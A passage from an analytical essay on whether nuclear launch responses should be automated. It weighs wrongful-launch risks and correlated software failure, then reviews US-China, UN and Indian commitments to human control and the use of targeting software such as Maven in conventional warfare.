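| Real attacks answered | 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 | 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 | +0.0015 |

Automation would add twelve wrongful launches for every extra attack it answered. The two numbers would be equal only if the chance of a real attack were 12 per cent per decade. Even then, automation would do more harm than good, because a wrongful launch starts a nuclear war, while answering an attack only retaliates in a war that has already begun.

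Defenders of automation can fairly argue that the prospect of retaliation deters attack, but on these figures automation would still start more wars than it prevented. Only 0.01 attacks are expected per decade, so deterring all of them would prevent 0.01 wars, while automation would start an additional 0.018.

Software could respond wrongly more often than people do even if it were better than any single officer. Suppose three officers supply the three independent checks described in the opening section. Each lets through 10 per cent of false alarms, but together they let through only 0.1 per cent. Now replace them with three copies of a program that accepts only 1 per cent of false alarms. The copies make the same mistakes on the same data, so together they still let through 1 per cent, ten times as many as the three officers did.

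Identical programs also repeat their mistakes from one night to the next until engineers find the fault, though a single repair then corrects every copy. Programs written by separate teams and using data from different sensors would fail together less often, but they would cost more and sometimes give conflicting results.

If automation lowered the rate of wrongful responses instead, it would improve both rows of the table. The argument therefore depends on whether the rate is nearer 0.1 or 1 per cent, and real alarms are too rare to establish which. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a program responds wrongly to fewer than 1 per cent of serious false alarms would take about 300 of them without a failure, or 1,500 years at two per decade. Engineers could simulate thousands of alarms in a week, but only the kinds that someone had anticipated.

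### What governments have promised about nuclear launch

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, the United States and China agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a broader agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A promise about the decision alone would still let software assess warnings and recommend responses, as long as a person gave the order. A president could keep that promise with only a few minutes to consider a confident recommendation and no time to question the evidence.

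The United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. They may have objected to the wording, which covers whole systems and refers to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, rather than to the principle that people should decide whether to use the weapons. The United States had accepted that principle in Peru. The resolution is not binding, so it has little force without the support of these four countries.

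India has since supported the principle. Its representative told the United Nations in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

American and Chinese officials also resumed talks in 2026, and after a summit in late September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. By 11 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the new dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The channel could help establish whether an incident was deliberate,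 but only if governments use it, and India reportedly failed to use its hotlines to Pakistan in 2022.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so for now it rests on Bessent's account of the conversation.

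### Conventional weapons

Rules for conventional weapons are looser, and armed forces are already reducing human delay. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2023 Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons as an American policy for keeping human oversight of the use of force, but a later administration could rewrite it. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but its approval did not make them law.

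International support for some kind of limit is broad. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants new law on human control over force (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The American position, however, has hardened. When a General Assembly committee voted on military AI in November 2024, only North Korea and Russia opposed the text, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a further resolution on the subject by 167 votes to 5, with the United States voting against.

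Software has made targeting much faster. Maven Smart System, an American program that combines sensor data and picks out possible targets, let twenty people match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Commanders still made the decisions. Kahn and colleagues, who report these figures, warn of a problem much like the one the Patriot crews had: even if no individual is biased, standing procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies.

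Conventional weapons can be treated differently for good reasons. A battery under missile attack has no time for a conference call, and a government can usually halt a bombing campaign after a mistake but cannot recall a nuclear missile. But software could wrongly mark an early-warning radar as an ordinary air-defence site, and a hurried officer could approve the strike. Damage to the radar, as in the 2024 drone attack at Armavir, could make a nuclear false alarm harder to check.
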